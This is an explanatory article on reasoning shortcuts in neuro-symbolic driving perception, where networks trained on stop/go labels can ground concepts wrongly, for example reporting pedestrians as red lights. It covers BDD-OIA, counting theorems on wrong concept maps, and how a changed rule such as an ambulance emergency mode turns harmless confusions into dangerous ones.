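# Grounding errors in driving perception that feeds a rule-based stop decision

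## From camera image to stop decision

Driving software can correctly stop for a pedestrian but record a red light as the reason. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a car whose neural network reports a red light whenever a red light or a pedestrian is in view. The traffic rule requires a stop for either one, so the car's stop decisions are all correct.

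The mistake can arise when a system splits the driving decision into two parts. A neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of hand-written instructions, turns the camera image into a report of what is in the scene. A written rule then derives from the report what the car should do. Recognition has to be learned from data because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Traffic law already exists in words, and learning to recognise objects does not teach a network the law. Gilpin and Ilievski point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* that a traffic-monitoring system may detect that a vehicle overlaps a bike lane and still be unable to deduce that this is a violation. A written rule supplies that step, and engineers can read and change it directly, which they cannot do with a network's numerical weights.

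### The chain from image to brakes

The stop decision starts with a camera image. In the research dataset described later, each image is 720 by 1,280 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 2.8 million numbers.

The concept extractor, the neural network in the chain, reduces these numbers to a handful of concepts, which are named yes-or-no properties of the scene such as "pedestrian" or "red light". It usually outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.9 for "red light", rather than a plain yes or no.

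At this point the same name refers both to whether a pedestrian is in the road (the true concept) and to whether the network reports one (the reported concept). Grounding is the link between the reported concept and the thing in the world it is named after. The term goes back to the "symbol grounding problem" that Stevan Harnad described in 1990, the problem of how abstract symbols connect to perceptual data. A grounding error is a systematic mismatch in which the reported concept responds to something other than what it is named after. The name doesn't prevent this because it is only a tag that a programmer attached to one of the network's outputs. Marconato and colleagues remark that people who write logical rules tend to assume that names and meanings match, since in ordinary logic programming they do.

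The stop rule, a written logical rule, then derives stop or go from the reported concepts. In the simplest version, the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule receives only the reported concepts, not the image, so it cannot correct a false report.

After a car decides to stop, a motion planner works out a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into brake pressure. The research models discussed here leave out both steps. They output "stop" for a still image, whereas a real car would follow the same pedestrian over many frames. They do not measure how late or how hard a car would brake after a wrong report.

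### Two ways to train the extractor

Training adjusts the weights of the network until its outputs match known answers. What matters for grounding is which answers the trainers have.

A perception network may be trained on images in which people have marked each pedestrian, vehicle and traffic light, often with a box, and it learns to reproduce those marks. Detectors in production cars usually learn this way, and many public driving datasets include such marks. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes several of these datasets, including BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos with object boxes, lane markings and drivable areas. In this kind of training, called concept supervision, each concept has its own correct label. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the training error increases, and the next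 adjustment pushes the network away from that mistake.

The training images may instead have only action labels, which give the correct decision, "stop" or "go". The network outputs concepts, and the rule derives a decision from them. The training procedure compares that decision with the label and passes the error back through the rule to the network. This requires a numerical form of the rule, in which a small change in a concept's value produces a small change in the decision. A model that combines a concept extractor with a written rule and is trained through both is called a neuro-symbolic predictor.

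Action labels are attractive because each image needs only one, whereas annotating every concept in every image is expensive, as Marconato and colleagues note. Sometimes the motion sensors of the car that recorded the video provide the label at no extra cost. Xu and colleagues tried labels of that kind and found them a poor guide to what a driver could have done. A driver who went straight may also have been free to turn. Of 11,236 training images, 6,773 were labelled "forward" and 4,258 "stop", while only 111 were labelled as left turns and 94 as right turns.

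When a model is trained only on action labels, its concepts are latent variables, which the model computes on the way to its answer and no one compares with the scene. Under the simple rule, a "go" label rules out both a pedestrian and a red light, but a "stop" label only implies that at least one of the two is present. Training therefore does not correct a grounding error that still gives the correct action label on every training example. The literature calls such an error a reasoning shortcut.

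### The probability of stopping

Since the extractor outputs probabilities, the rule has to work with probabilities too. DeepProbLog, a widely studied neuro-symbolic system, handles this by adding up cases. The probability of an action is the summed probability of all concept combinations from which the rule derives that action:

P(action | image) = Σ P(c | image), summed over every combination c from which the rule derives the action.

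When the only possible decisions are "stop" and "go", each combination leads to exactly one of them, so their probabilities add up to 1 without correction.

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the network reports a red light with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian with probability 0.2. If the two reports are independent, the probability of each combination is a product:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
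|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three stop rows sum to 0.92. It is quicker to subtract the one case in which the car may go: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The example also includes a green light with probability 0.1, but the stop rule doesn't use it, so it doesn't enter the sum. Independence here applies to the network's uncertainty about one image, not to lights and pedestrians in traffic, where people tend to cross when the cars have red.

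Training maximises the log probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the training images. With the same numbers, suppose the label is "stop". Raising the red-light report by 0.01 raises the stop probability by 0.008, while raising the pedestrian report by 0.01 raises it by only 0.001. Training therefore mostly strengthens the red-light report, whether the image shows a red light or a person in the road, because the formula gives the same slopes in both cases. If the label is "go", the model has given the correct label a probability of only 0.08, and training lowers both reports.

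Each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations in the sum, so 21 concepts give 2²¹ combinations, slightly more than two million, for every image. DeepProbLog avoids listing them by compiling the rule in advance into a compact circuit that gives the same total.

Other neuro-symbolic predictors use the rule differently, which changes what it guarantees. DeepProbLog still applies the rule when the model is in use, and gives zero probability to any decision that contradicts the predicted concepts. The Semantic Loss method uses the rule only during training, as a penalty on inconsistent outputs, so the trained network's decisions on new images can violate it. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive Learning starts from the correct label, looks for the concept combination closest to the network's prediction that would justify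 that label, and trains the network on that combination as if a person had annotated it. None of the four methods, in its basic form, requires anyone to inspect the concepts.

### The BDD-OIA dataset

Most of the driving evidence on grounding errors in later sections comes from BDD-OIA (BDD Object Induced Actions), a dataset that Xu and colleagues introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They found existing driving data too easy because most footage shows a car simply moving forward, so they selected clips from BDD100K with at least five pedestrians or bicycle riders and more than five vehicles, across different weather conditions and times of day. (The paper's project page gives a looser condition, with "or" instead of "and" between the two counts.) The dataset contains 22,924 five-second clips, with an average of 8.0 pedestrians per image,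 compared with 1.2 in BDD100K as a whole.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked which of four actions were permissible in each clip: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, and turn right. Several actions can be permissible at once. Lane changes count as turns because BDD100K contains few real turns. The workers also marked which of 21 explanations applied, and neuro-symbolic researchers use these explanations as the 21 binary concepts. Xu and colleagues used only the last frame of each clip in their experiments, with 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

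The annotations started out as explanations, so "person" is true in this dataset when a worker judged that a person was a reason for the driver's action. A visible pedestrian on the pavement who gives the driver no reason to stop may not be labelled. The counts are also very uneven. "Traffic light is green" occurs 7,805 times, "obstacle: rider" 5,255 times and "obstacle: person" 163 times. About thirty riders to one person is surprising in scenes selected partly for their pedestrians, and the published table may have a mislabelled row. Whatever the cause, anyone who wants to study the pedestrian concept on real images has few positive examples.

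BDD-OIA doesn't include a rule, so researchers who use it for neuro-symbolic prediction have to add one. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues wrote one that covers all 21 concepts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). It assigns red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider and other obstacle to the stop action. It doesn't allow stopping together with moving forward, or a clear road together with an obstacle. A left turn requires at least one enabling concept (a left-turn lane, a green light for the turn, or a car ahead that is turning left) and no blocking concept (no left lane, an obstacle in the left lane, or a solid line). *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses the same rule. The version with only a red light, a green light and a pedestrian is simplified to explain the problem.

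The extractor in the 2023 experiments began with an object detector that had already been trained on annotated objects and fine-tuned on BDD100K. Further pre-trained layers condensed the detector's output into 2,048 numbers, which a smaller network learned to turn into the 21 concepts. So even the models that learned their concepts from action labels alone relied on a detector trained on annotated objects, though they had no annotations linking a particular output to its concept name.

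The dataset is still in use. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the single frames to 15-frame clips, and *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses slightly fewer images (22,835). In both, as in the original, the model chooses among annotated actions, and its choice does not affect what the camera records next.

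### Where perception and rules meet in current systems

The two-part chain resembles the older design of self-driving systems more closely than the newer ones. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional design as a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control. They fault it for losing information between modules and for relying too heavily on predefined rules, which break down in ambiguous situations. A stop rule fits into the planning stage, but the reports it receives there are richer than yes-or-no concepts and normally include an object's position and motion.

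Developers still defend a modular structure. Mobileye's *Compound AI*, a company post of July 2025, divides autonomy into sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models, and adds several independent kinds of sensor. Mobileye's written rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of analytic calculations that separate acceptable manoeuvres from unacceptable ones. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), the company presents RSS as its way of handling planning errors, one of four types of error in its safety architecture. Even a correct RSS calculation depends on correct perception of the road users it covers. Gilpin and Ilievski also mention a system of logical rules in use at BMW, but their source is a supplier's blog, which is weak evidence of what runs in the cars.

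End-to-end systems are at the other extreme, with one learned model that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands. In its investor slides, Mobileye, a competitor, classifies Tesla's system as end-to-end and Waymo's and its own as compound. A pure end-to-end model has no named concept between image and action and no stop rule that uses one, so it cannot mislabel a pedestrian at an intermediate step, though it may well respond to the wrong features of a scene.

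Between the extremes, engineers put a rule-based check around a learned driver. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes two forms. The first surrounds an end-to-end model with constraints from physics and the rules of the road. He considers it safer than the bare model but still hard to inspect and validate. The second, which GM favours, adds perception decoders, parts of the network that output maps and tracks of moving objects in a form people can read. Guardrails then test the proposed trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. This is a developer's account of its own product strategy and includes no test results.

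GM's design keeps the chain described in this section, but only as one path among several. The guardrails can use the decoder outputs, and a guardrail that receives "no pedestrian" when one is present will pass a trajectory it should reject. The trajectory generator also receives the network's internal representations directly, without named categories, so the car might brake for a person the decoder missed, or fail to brake for one it reported. In such a system, a grounding error in the decoder weakens the check and the explanation but does not fully determine what the car does.

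The older vocabulary of concepts and rules also fits poorly with proposals to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for reasoning in a driving system. Yu and colleagues, who favour this approach, describe such reasoning as learned and expressed in language rather than symbolic in the classical sense. They concede that it is slow for a vehicle that must decide within milliseconds. In such a system, a fixed stop rule would be at most one component of the decision.

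How much a system relies on its written checks also depends on its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. Agarwal plans to use one GM system as the basis for products ranging from driver assistance to driverless cars, each with its own domain and safety requirements. The same perception decoders could therefore serve both a motorway assistant and a driverless city car, though the city car would encounter far more pedestrians.

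Training calls for the most caution when applying findings from the research models to cars. In GM's design, learning signals from the trajectory flow back into the network's shared layers, which is somewhat like training through a stop rule. But Agarwal also describes training components separately beforehand, and gives no example of a decoder that learned what a pedestrian is from driving decisions alone. In the opening example, the error can arise because only the action label constrains the concept. Training a detector on annotated pedestrians largely removes that cause. The detector can still confuse objects for other reasons, such as poor annotations or unfamiliar scenes, and the stop rule still cannot correct the mistake.

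## How a stop rule lets wrong concepts through training

A "stop" label fits several different reports of the same scene, so training on action labels alone can leave wrong concepts in place. For a small rule, one can count all the wrong reports that survive training, and general theorems cover rules with too many concepts to list.

### Definition of a reasoning shortcut

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues defined a reasoning shortcut as a concept extractor that fits the action labels as well as any extractor of its kind could, but whose concept probabilities differ from the true ones. Requiring the best possible fit excludes ordinary mistakes. A network that misses pedestrians and therefore outputs "go" fits the labels badly, and more training or more images can improve it.

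The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues defines a reasoning shortcut in terms of the network's concept map instead of the network itself. The map is a table that gives, for each combination of true concepts, the combination that the network reports. The correct map matches every combination to itself. A reasoning shortcut is any other map that the network could learn and that still lets the rule derive the correct action for every combination in the training data. Under this definition, a network that reports the concepts in every training image correctly still has a reasoning shortcut if it would misreport a combination missing from the training data.

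No trained network reaches the best possible fit, so researchers apply the definition loosely. Marconato and colleagues accepted models with a likelihood of at least 0.95 in their experiments on small tasks. Models trained on BDD-OIA fall much further short of a perfect action score, so a poor concept score for these models can reflect ordinary error as well as a shortcut.

### Counting the maps for one rule

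The rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" has two concepts, whose true values can combine in four ways. The table shows the correct map and three shortcuts.

| True scene | Action | Correct map | All reported as red light | All reported as pedestrian | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | stop | red light | red light | pedestrian | pedestrian |
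| pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| both | stop | both | red light | pedestrian | both |

"Neither" is the only combination that means go, so the network must report that scene correctly. It can report each of the other three scenes, independently, as any of the three stop combinations. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 maps from scenes to reported combinations that always produce the right action. One of these is correct and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps, so the action labels rule out 229.

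This count already assumes ideal data, in which every combination occurs and every label is right. More images cannot lower it, because each one repeats a combination for which all 27 maps give the correct action.

Adding a third concept greatly increases the number of perfect maps. Marconato and colleagues also use a version of the rule in which the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean stop, which gives 7⁷ × 1 = 823,543 perfect maps, including the correct one. If the network has a green-light concept but the rule ignores it, six combinations mean stop and two mean go, which gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624. Requiring a green light makes the rule more cautious but constrains the concepts less, because more combinations share the "stop" label.

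These counts are not probabilities, because a network does not draw its map at random. If there are 26 shortcuts, it does not follow that the network finds the correct map once in 27 attempts. Two experiments in the 2023 paper, both with training data that contained every combination, show how much the count and the probability can differ. In one task, the label was the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd). Four combinations lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps give the correct label for every combination. With DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, every model that fitted the labels well had learned a shortcut.

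The other task was to add two handwritten digits. A network that reads both digits together has more than 10⁷⁸ possible perfect maps, so a random draw would almost never pick the correct one. The share of well-fitting models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 100% for Logic Tensor Networks and 82.9% for the Semantic Loss. About one in six Semantic Loss models therefore avoided a shortcut, far more than a random draw would. These are toy tasks, and their percentages are weak evidence of how often a network would confuse pedestrians with red lights.

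### Why training may drift towards a wrong map

The earlier example, with a red light reported at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.2, shows how a shortcut can take hold, because a "stop" label strengthens the already stronger report more. It pushes the red-light report up about eight times as hard as the pedestrian report, since the slopes of the log probability that training maximises are 0.8 / 0.92 ≈ 0.87 and 0.1 / 0.92 ≈ 0.11. A network usually computes an unbounded score for each concept and converts it into a probability with a sigmoid function. If the slopes are taken with respect to those scores, their ratio equals the ratio of the reported probabilities, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

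The imbalance also means that the error nearly disappears while the pedestrian report is still low. If the two scores could move freely for this one image, the pedestrian report would have reached only about 0.32 by the time the red-light report climbed to 0.99. The stop probability would then be above 0.99, leaving hardly any error to push the pedestrian report higher.

If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, training should not raise the red-light report. Because training changes the network's weights, that report also tends to rise for similar images, including those of other pedestrians. Images labelled "go" lower both the red-light and pedestrian reports, but none of them contains a pedestrian, so they never penalise the network for reporting a pedestrian as a red light.

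The calculation starts with an unexplained lean towards "red light", which might come from the random starting weights or from red lights being easier to pick out. If the two starting values were swapped, training would favour the pedestrian report. The example makes drift plausible but does not establish its rate.

### Non-identifiability and the counting theorem

The freedom in the stop rule is an instance of a general result. Write f(x) for the extractor's report on image x, f*(x) for the true concepts, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an action. Marconato and colleagues prove that a neuro-symbolic predictor fits the labels as well as possible if and only if

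β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for practically every image x in the training distribution.

If β maps two different concept combinations to the same action, this equation has solutions other than f = f*, so even an unlimited supply of labelled images does not determine the extractor. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

The counting theorem gives the number of wrong solutions. Let α be a concept map and g a combination of true concepts. Then

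number of shortcuts = (number of learnable maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

The subtracted 1 is the correct map. The 2023 version of the theorem leaves it in, so it gives 27 for the simple stop rule where the overview's formula gives 26. (The overview's text still places the threshold for trouble at a count above 1, which fits the older formula. After the subtraction, a count of 1 already means that one shortcut exists.)

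If the network can learn any map and every combination occurs in training, the number of perfect maps is the product of M^M over all actions, where M is the number of combinations that lead to the action. The factors 3³ and 7⁷ come from actions with three and seven such combinations. With k yes-or-no concepts, there are (2^k)^(2^k) maps to check. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, that number has more than 13 million digits.

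Replacing one neuro-symbolic method with another does not change the number of wrong concept assignments that can get through training. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning handle the extractor's uncertain outputs differently, but they all apply the same logical rule when those outputs are certain. According to the overview, the Semantic Loss behaves essentially the same way.

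The theorem covers only deterministic maps, in which the network predicts a single combination with certainty for each kind of scene. Averages of these maps can also fit perfectly. For a lone pedestrian, an extractor could give probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only", and the stop probability would still be 1. Any other split works equally well, so two perfect maps produce infinitely many shortcuts. DeepProbLog cannot express this average because it treats the predictions as independent, and two independent predictions of 0.5 give a stop probability of only 0.75. It can still express an average in which "red light" has probability 1 and "pedestrian" has probability 0.5.

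If there are no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that fits perfectly reports the true concepts, so there are no uncertain shortcuts either. According to the overview, this holds when the model satisfies a condition called extremality. A model that divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different actions must be less sure of its action than it would be with the better of the two alone. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy this condition.

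All these exact results rest on assumptions about the data. The action label must depend on the image only through the true concepts, each image must determine its concepts unambiguously, and the rule must give exactly one action for each combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider the images in BDD-OIA unambiguous, which is optimistic for road scenes, where a parked van can hide most of a pedestrian. A worker may also have marked "stop" because of something outside the 21 concepts, such as the speed of an approaching car. In such cases the exact count no longer holds, though nothing suggests that ambiguity would make the concepts easier to learn. The 2023 paper shows that when the rule no longer fixes a single action, new shortcuts can appear that are not averages of deterministic ones.

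The results also assume training on action labels alone, so the figures of 27 and 823,543 do not apply to a production detector trained on annotated pedestrians. They would apply to a part of a car's perception trained only through driving decisions.

### Perfect actions and unbounded concept error

Counting wrong maps gives the same weight to one that misreports a single rare scene as to one that misreports all pedestrians. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) measure severity by shortcut risk, which is the concept loss minus the action loss. The concept loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the true concept combination, and the action loss is the same average for the correct action.

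Their analysis also measures how much a rule reveals about the concepts, using the knowledge complexity. This is the average number of concept combinations that contradict an action label in the data. Under the simple stop rule, a "go" label contradicts three of the four combinations and a "stop" label contradicts one. If both labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The highest useful value is one less than the number of combinations, here 3, and the data reach it only if every label leaves exactly one combination possible. For the version with the green light, the value is 1 plus 6 times the share of "go" labels, so even one "stop" image keeps it below the maximum of 7.

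Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the value is below this maximum, some extractor has zero action loss and infinite concept loss. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function from images to concepts. For example, an extractor might assign probability 1 to "red light only" for an image of a lone pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is then 1, so the action loss is −ln 1 = 0. The true combination, "pedestrian only", has probability 0, so the concept loss, −ln 0, is infinite.

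One confident false report is enough to make the result infinite, because the logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so an infinite result does not mean that all concepts are wrong. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful extractor as wrong on every sample, but this cannot happen under the stop rule, since a "go" label leaves only one possible combination of concepts and the extractor must report it correctly. The theorem also shows only that such an extractor exists, not that training will find it.

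When the network cannot represent every function, Yang and colleagues obtain upper limits. They consider networks that never become very confident and networks that have already learned, through pre-training, to give every wrong combination a low probability. In both cases the expected shortcut risk is at most

½ ln(C − D) + γ,

where C is the number of combinations, D the knowledge complexity and γ a constant that depends on the restriction. When they estimate the risk from a finite training set, further terms appear, some of which shrink as the number of images grows. The terms for the rule and the restriction remain, so more data of the same kind helps only up to a point.

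The limits show the direction of the effect better than its size. For the simple stop rule with equally common labels, the first term is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. But if pre-training keeps the probability of each of the three wrong combinations below 0.01, the true combination has a probability of at least 0.97, so the concept loss cannot exceed −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. In this small case, this pre-training assumption alone gives a much stronger guarantee than the theorem.

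### Four factors

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the network. All four factors appear in the counting formula, and applying it to the simple stop rule shows what effect each can have.

| Training conditions | Maps with perfect actions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations occur, any map learnable | 27 | 26 |
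| A separate action label for each combination | 1 | 0 |
| No pedestrian without a red light in the data | 36 | 35 |
| Different scenes must receive different reports | 6 | 5 |
| Each report depends only on its own object | 1 | 0 |
| Each report depends only on its own object, and no pedestrian without a red light in the data | 2 | 1 |

The rule matters most when many combinations of concepts lead to the same action. The overview contrasts "A or B", which has the same form as the stop rule, with a rule that gives each of the four combinations its own label and so allows no shortcuts. A driving dataset could approach this with separate labels for stopping at the line, giving way to a person, doing both, and driving on. Such labels would come close to annotating the concepts themselves.

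Gaps in the training data allow more maps. If every pedestrian in the data crosses in front of a red light, the network may report a lone pedestrian as any of the four combinations, and the number of possible maps rises from 27 to 36. Nine of these maps report a lone pedestrian as an empty road, so the rule would let the car drive on. With complete data, all 26 shortcuts still stop the car when it should stop, as long as the rule stays the same. Changing the rule, for example to let an ambulance pass red lights, can make those shortcuts dangerous too.

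Besides the action labels, the training objective can include concept supervision or a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image from the network's internal description, which includes the reported concepts. In the idealised analysis, the reconstruction penalty rules out maps that give two different scenes the same report. Only six maps remain for the stop rule, but one of them completely swaps pedestrians and red lights.

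The architecture determines which maps the network can learn. If each report can depend only on the object it is named after, the network cannot report a pedestrian as a red light, and with complete data only the correct map remains possible. In the experiments with parity and digit addition, this restriction reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero for all three methods. Separating the concepts was easy there because each digit came as its own image and the same network could process them one at a time, whereas a dashcam frame contains the pedestrian and the traffic light together.

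Even this restriction fails when the data have gaps. If all pedestrians in training appear with a red light, a network with separate reports can stop correctly every time without ever reporting a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues saw a similar failure in networks that read two digits separately and were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Depending on the method, F1 scores ranged from 85.1 to 99.3 for the sums, but only from 0.1 to 0.3 for the digits themselves.

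### How hard the question is for larger rules

Analyzing the stop rule with two concepts takes one line of arithmetic. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that the same questions are computationally hard for rules in general. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative map proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly, but nobody knows a comparably short proof of absence that works for every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes every shortcut is NP-hard when each constraint fixes the meaning of one or more outputs. These are worst-case results, and a particular driving rule may be much easier to analyze.

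Swapping each pair of concepts is a quick way to test whether the constraints rule out wrong concepts. Takemura and colleagues show that every swap must break a constraint, but that this is not sufficient. In their counterexample, three outputs must stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one higher than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one satisfies them all.

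Takemura and colleagues use simpler maps than the tables above. Each map assigns one concept name to each network output, and their theory covers only one-to-one assignments. For the stop rule, this leaves the correct assignment and the swap. It excludes the error from the opening example, in which pedestrians and red lights both appear as "red light". They argue that this restriction loses nothing if the intended assignment is the only valid one, but that is true only if the check also covered assignments in which outputs share a name. Their results for MNIST-Half, a digit task, show no one-to-one shortcuts, but two when outputs may share a name. A task can therefore pass the one-to-one check and still allow this kind of error, where two concepts get the same name.

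For BDD-OIA, with its 21 outputs, their search reached its preset limit of 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second, both with and without the one-to-one restriction, so the actual number may be far higher. But the search used only a handful of made-up samples for each task, not the labelled BDD-OIA images. More samples can only remove valid assignments, and it is unknown how many would remain valid on all 16,082 training images.

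## When wrong concepts change what the car does

If a car stops for every pedestrian and every red light, a person crossing in front of it is equally safe whether the network outputs "pedestrian" or "red light". Someone could therefore dismiss confusion between two reasons to stop as a minor labeling error, and prefer to work on scenes where the car fails to stop.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues accept much of this. Neuro-symbolic predictors are meant to make accurate decisions that comply with the rule, learn concepts that engineers can reuse in other tasks, and give explanations that people can follow. Reasoning shortcuts damage reuse and explanation but do not affect accuracy or compliance, so Marconato and colleagues conclude that they are not an issue where only the decisions matter. The count for the simple stop rule is consistent with this, since all 26 shortcuts lead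 to the correct action when the data is complete and the rule is unchanged. Some confusions may always be harmless. The overview's example is the type of obstacle on the road, which may make no difference to the decision.

Complying with the rule doesn't guarantee that a decision is right for the scene, because compliance depends only on the concepts the network outputs. If the network outputs "empty road" while someone is crossing, "go" still complies. Accuracy is judged against the scene, but the training labels establish it only for the conditions they cover.

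### Images, combinations and rules

The term "out of distribution" covers three changes. The images may look different, as they do at night or in snow, while the objects and the rule stay the same. Familiar objects may appear in new combinations. Or the rule may change while the scenes stay the same.

Any extractor can fail on unfamiliar images. The condition for a perfect fit applies only to images from the training distribution, so on a snowy night a network with the correct concept map may miss a pedestrian as easily as one with a shortcut. Such a miss is an ordinary recognition failure, not evidence of a grounding error. Input monitors are meant to catch unfamiliar images by comparing incoming images with the training images. They would raise no alarm if the rule changed but the images were still familiar.

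### A new rule for the same concepts

The standard example of a changed rule comes from the 2023 paper in which Marconato and colleagues defined reasoning shortcuts. They reuse concepts learned under the stop rule in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The overview's version allows this only when no pedestrian is on the street, so in an emergency the ambulance should stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. To keep the count simple, assume that the crew switches on the emergency mode, so the network does not have to recognise an emergency.

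Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the image contains a pedestrian and no red light, but the network reports a red light with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian with probability 0.2. Under the ordinary rule, the stop probability is 0.92. In an emergency, the calculation leaves out the red-light report, so the stop probability falls to 0.2 for the same image and network.

The 27 maps that fit complete training data fall into three groups under the emergency rule. A report of "red light" alone now leads to "go", while "pedestrian" or "both" still leads to "stop". All 27 maps report the empty road correctly. For a red light alone, only one of the three possible reports leads to the right action. In each of the two scenes with a pedestrian, two of the three do. So 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps act correctly in every scene. Another 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stop for every pedestrian but also stop at red lights with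 nobody in the road. The other 15 drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. The table shows one map from each group, with the reported concepts and the resulting action.

| True scene | Right action in an emergency | One of the 4 correct maps | One of the 8 maps with needless stops | One of the 15 maps that drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither: go | neither: go | neither: go |
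| red light only | go | red light: go | pedestrian: stop | red light: go |
| pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian: stop | pedestrian: stop | red light: go |
| both | stop | pedestrian: stop | pedestrian: stop | red light: go |

The map in the third column is a shortcut because the network omits the red light whenever a pedestrian is present. The ambulance has to stop in that scene anyway, so the omission does not change what it does. Three of the 26 shortcuts are harmless in this way, and the correct map brings the group to four. The map in the fourth column delays the ambulance at every red light, which may matter a great deal to the patient but endangers nobody in the road.

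Of the 15 dangerous maps, six fail only when there is a pedestrian and no red light, six fail only when there is a pedestrian and a red light, and three fail in both scenes. The map that completely swaps the two concepts is in the first group. With that map, the ambulance waits at a red light when nobody is crossing and drives on when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

As before, the counts are not probabilities, but they show that wrong concepts can stop being harmless when the rule changes. Maps that agreed on every decision under the old rule disagree under the new one, and nobody can tell from the old decisions which map the network has learned. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tried an ambulance rule on rendered traffic scenes, and the action scores of all their models fell.

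If a detector in a production car reported lone pedestrians as red lights, the emergency rule would lead to the same wrong decision, however the detector came to make that error. The research on reasoning shortcuts has not shown that detectors trained on annotated pedestrians learn to make such errors.

### Combinations missing from the training data

The car can also fail under the original rule. Suppose no training frame shows a pedestrian and a red light together, perhaps because the pedestrians all come from residential streets without traffic lights and the red lights from junctions on fast roads where nobody walks. The labels then constrain only three of the four scenes. The network must identify the empty road correctly, but it can give any of three outputs for a lone red light, any of three for a lone pedestrian, and any of four for the unseen combination, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 maps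 fit the data.

In nine of the 36 maps, the network outputs "neither" when a pedestrian and a red light are both present, so the stop rule derives "go". The car stopped for every pedestrian and every red light in its training data, but it drives on when both appear at once. Changing the rule makes this worse. Under the ambulance's emergency rule, 24 of the 36 maps cause the vehicle to drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian.

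The count is the same as for data in which every pedestrian appears with a red light, but the two gaps have different effects when the network's report of each object can depend only on that object. Such a network learns to report red lights and pedestrians each from scenes where one appears without the other, so it will also report both correctly when they appear together. If the data instead lacks scenes with only a pedestrian, as in the earlier example, the network may never learn to report pedestrians. Images of each hazard alone are therefore more useful for training such a network than images of both together.

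Two reasons to stop could cancel each other out if the network's reports depend partly on the surroundings. This would not happen in a network that responded to lamps and people separately. In the imagined data, every red light hangs over an empty crossing, and every pedestrian appears in a street without a red light. A network might therefore use the empty crossing as evidence for "red light" and the missing red light as evidence for "pedestrian". Both reports would then weaken in a scene containing a red light and a pedestrian. This is a possible mechanism, not a reported finding.

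More training images of the same three scenes do not remove the nine maps. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues point out that theorems limiting the error of learned concepts rule out every shortcut only if the training data contain all combinations.

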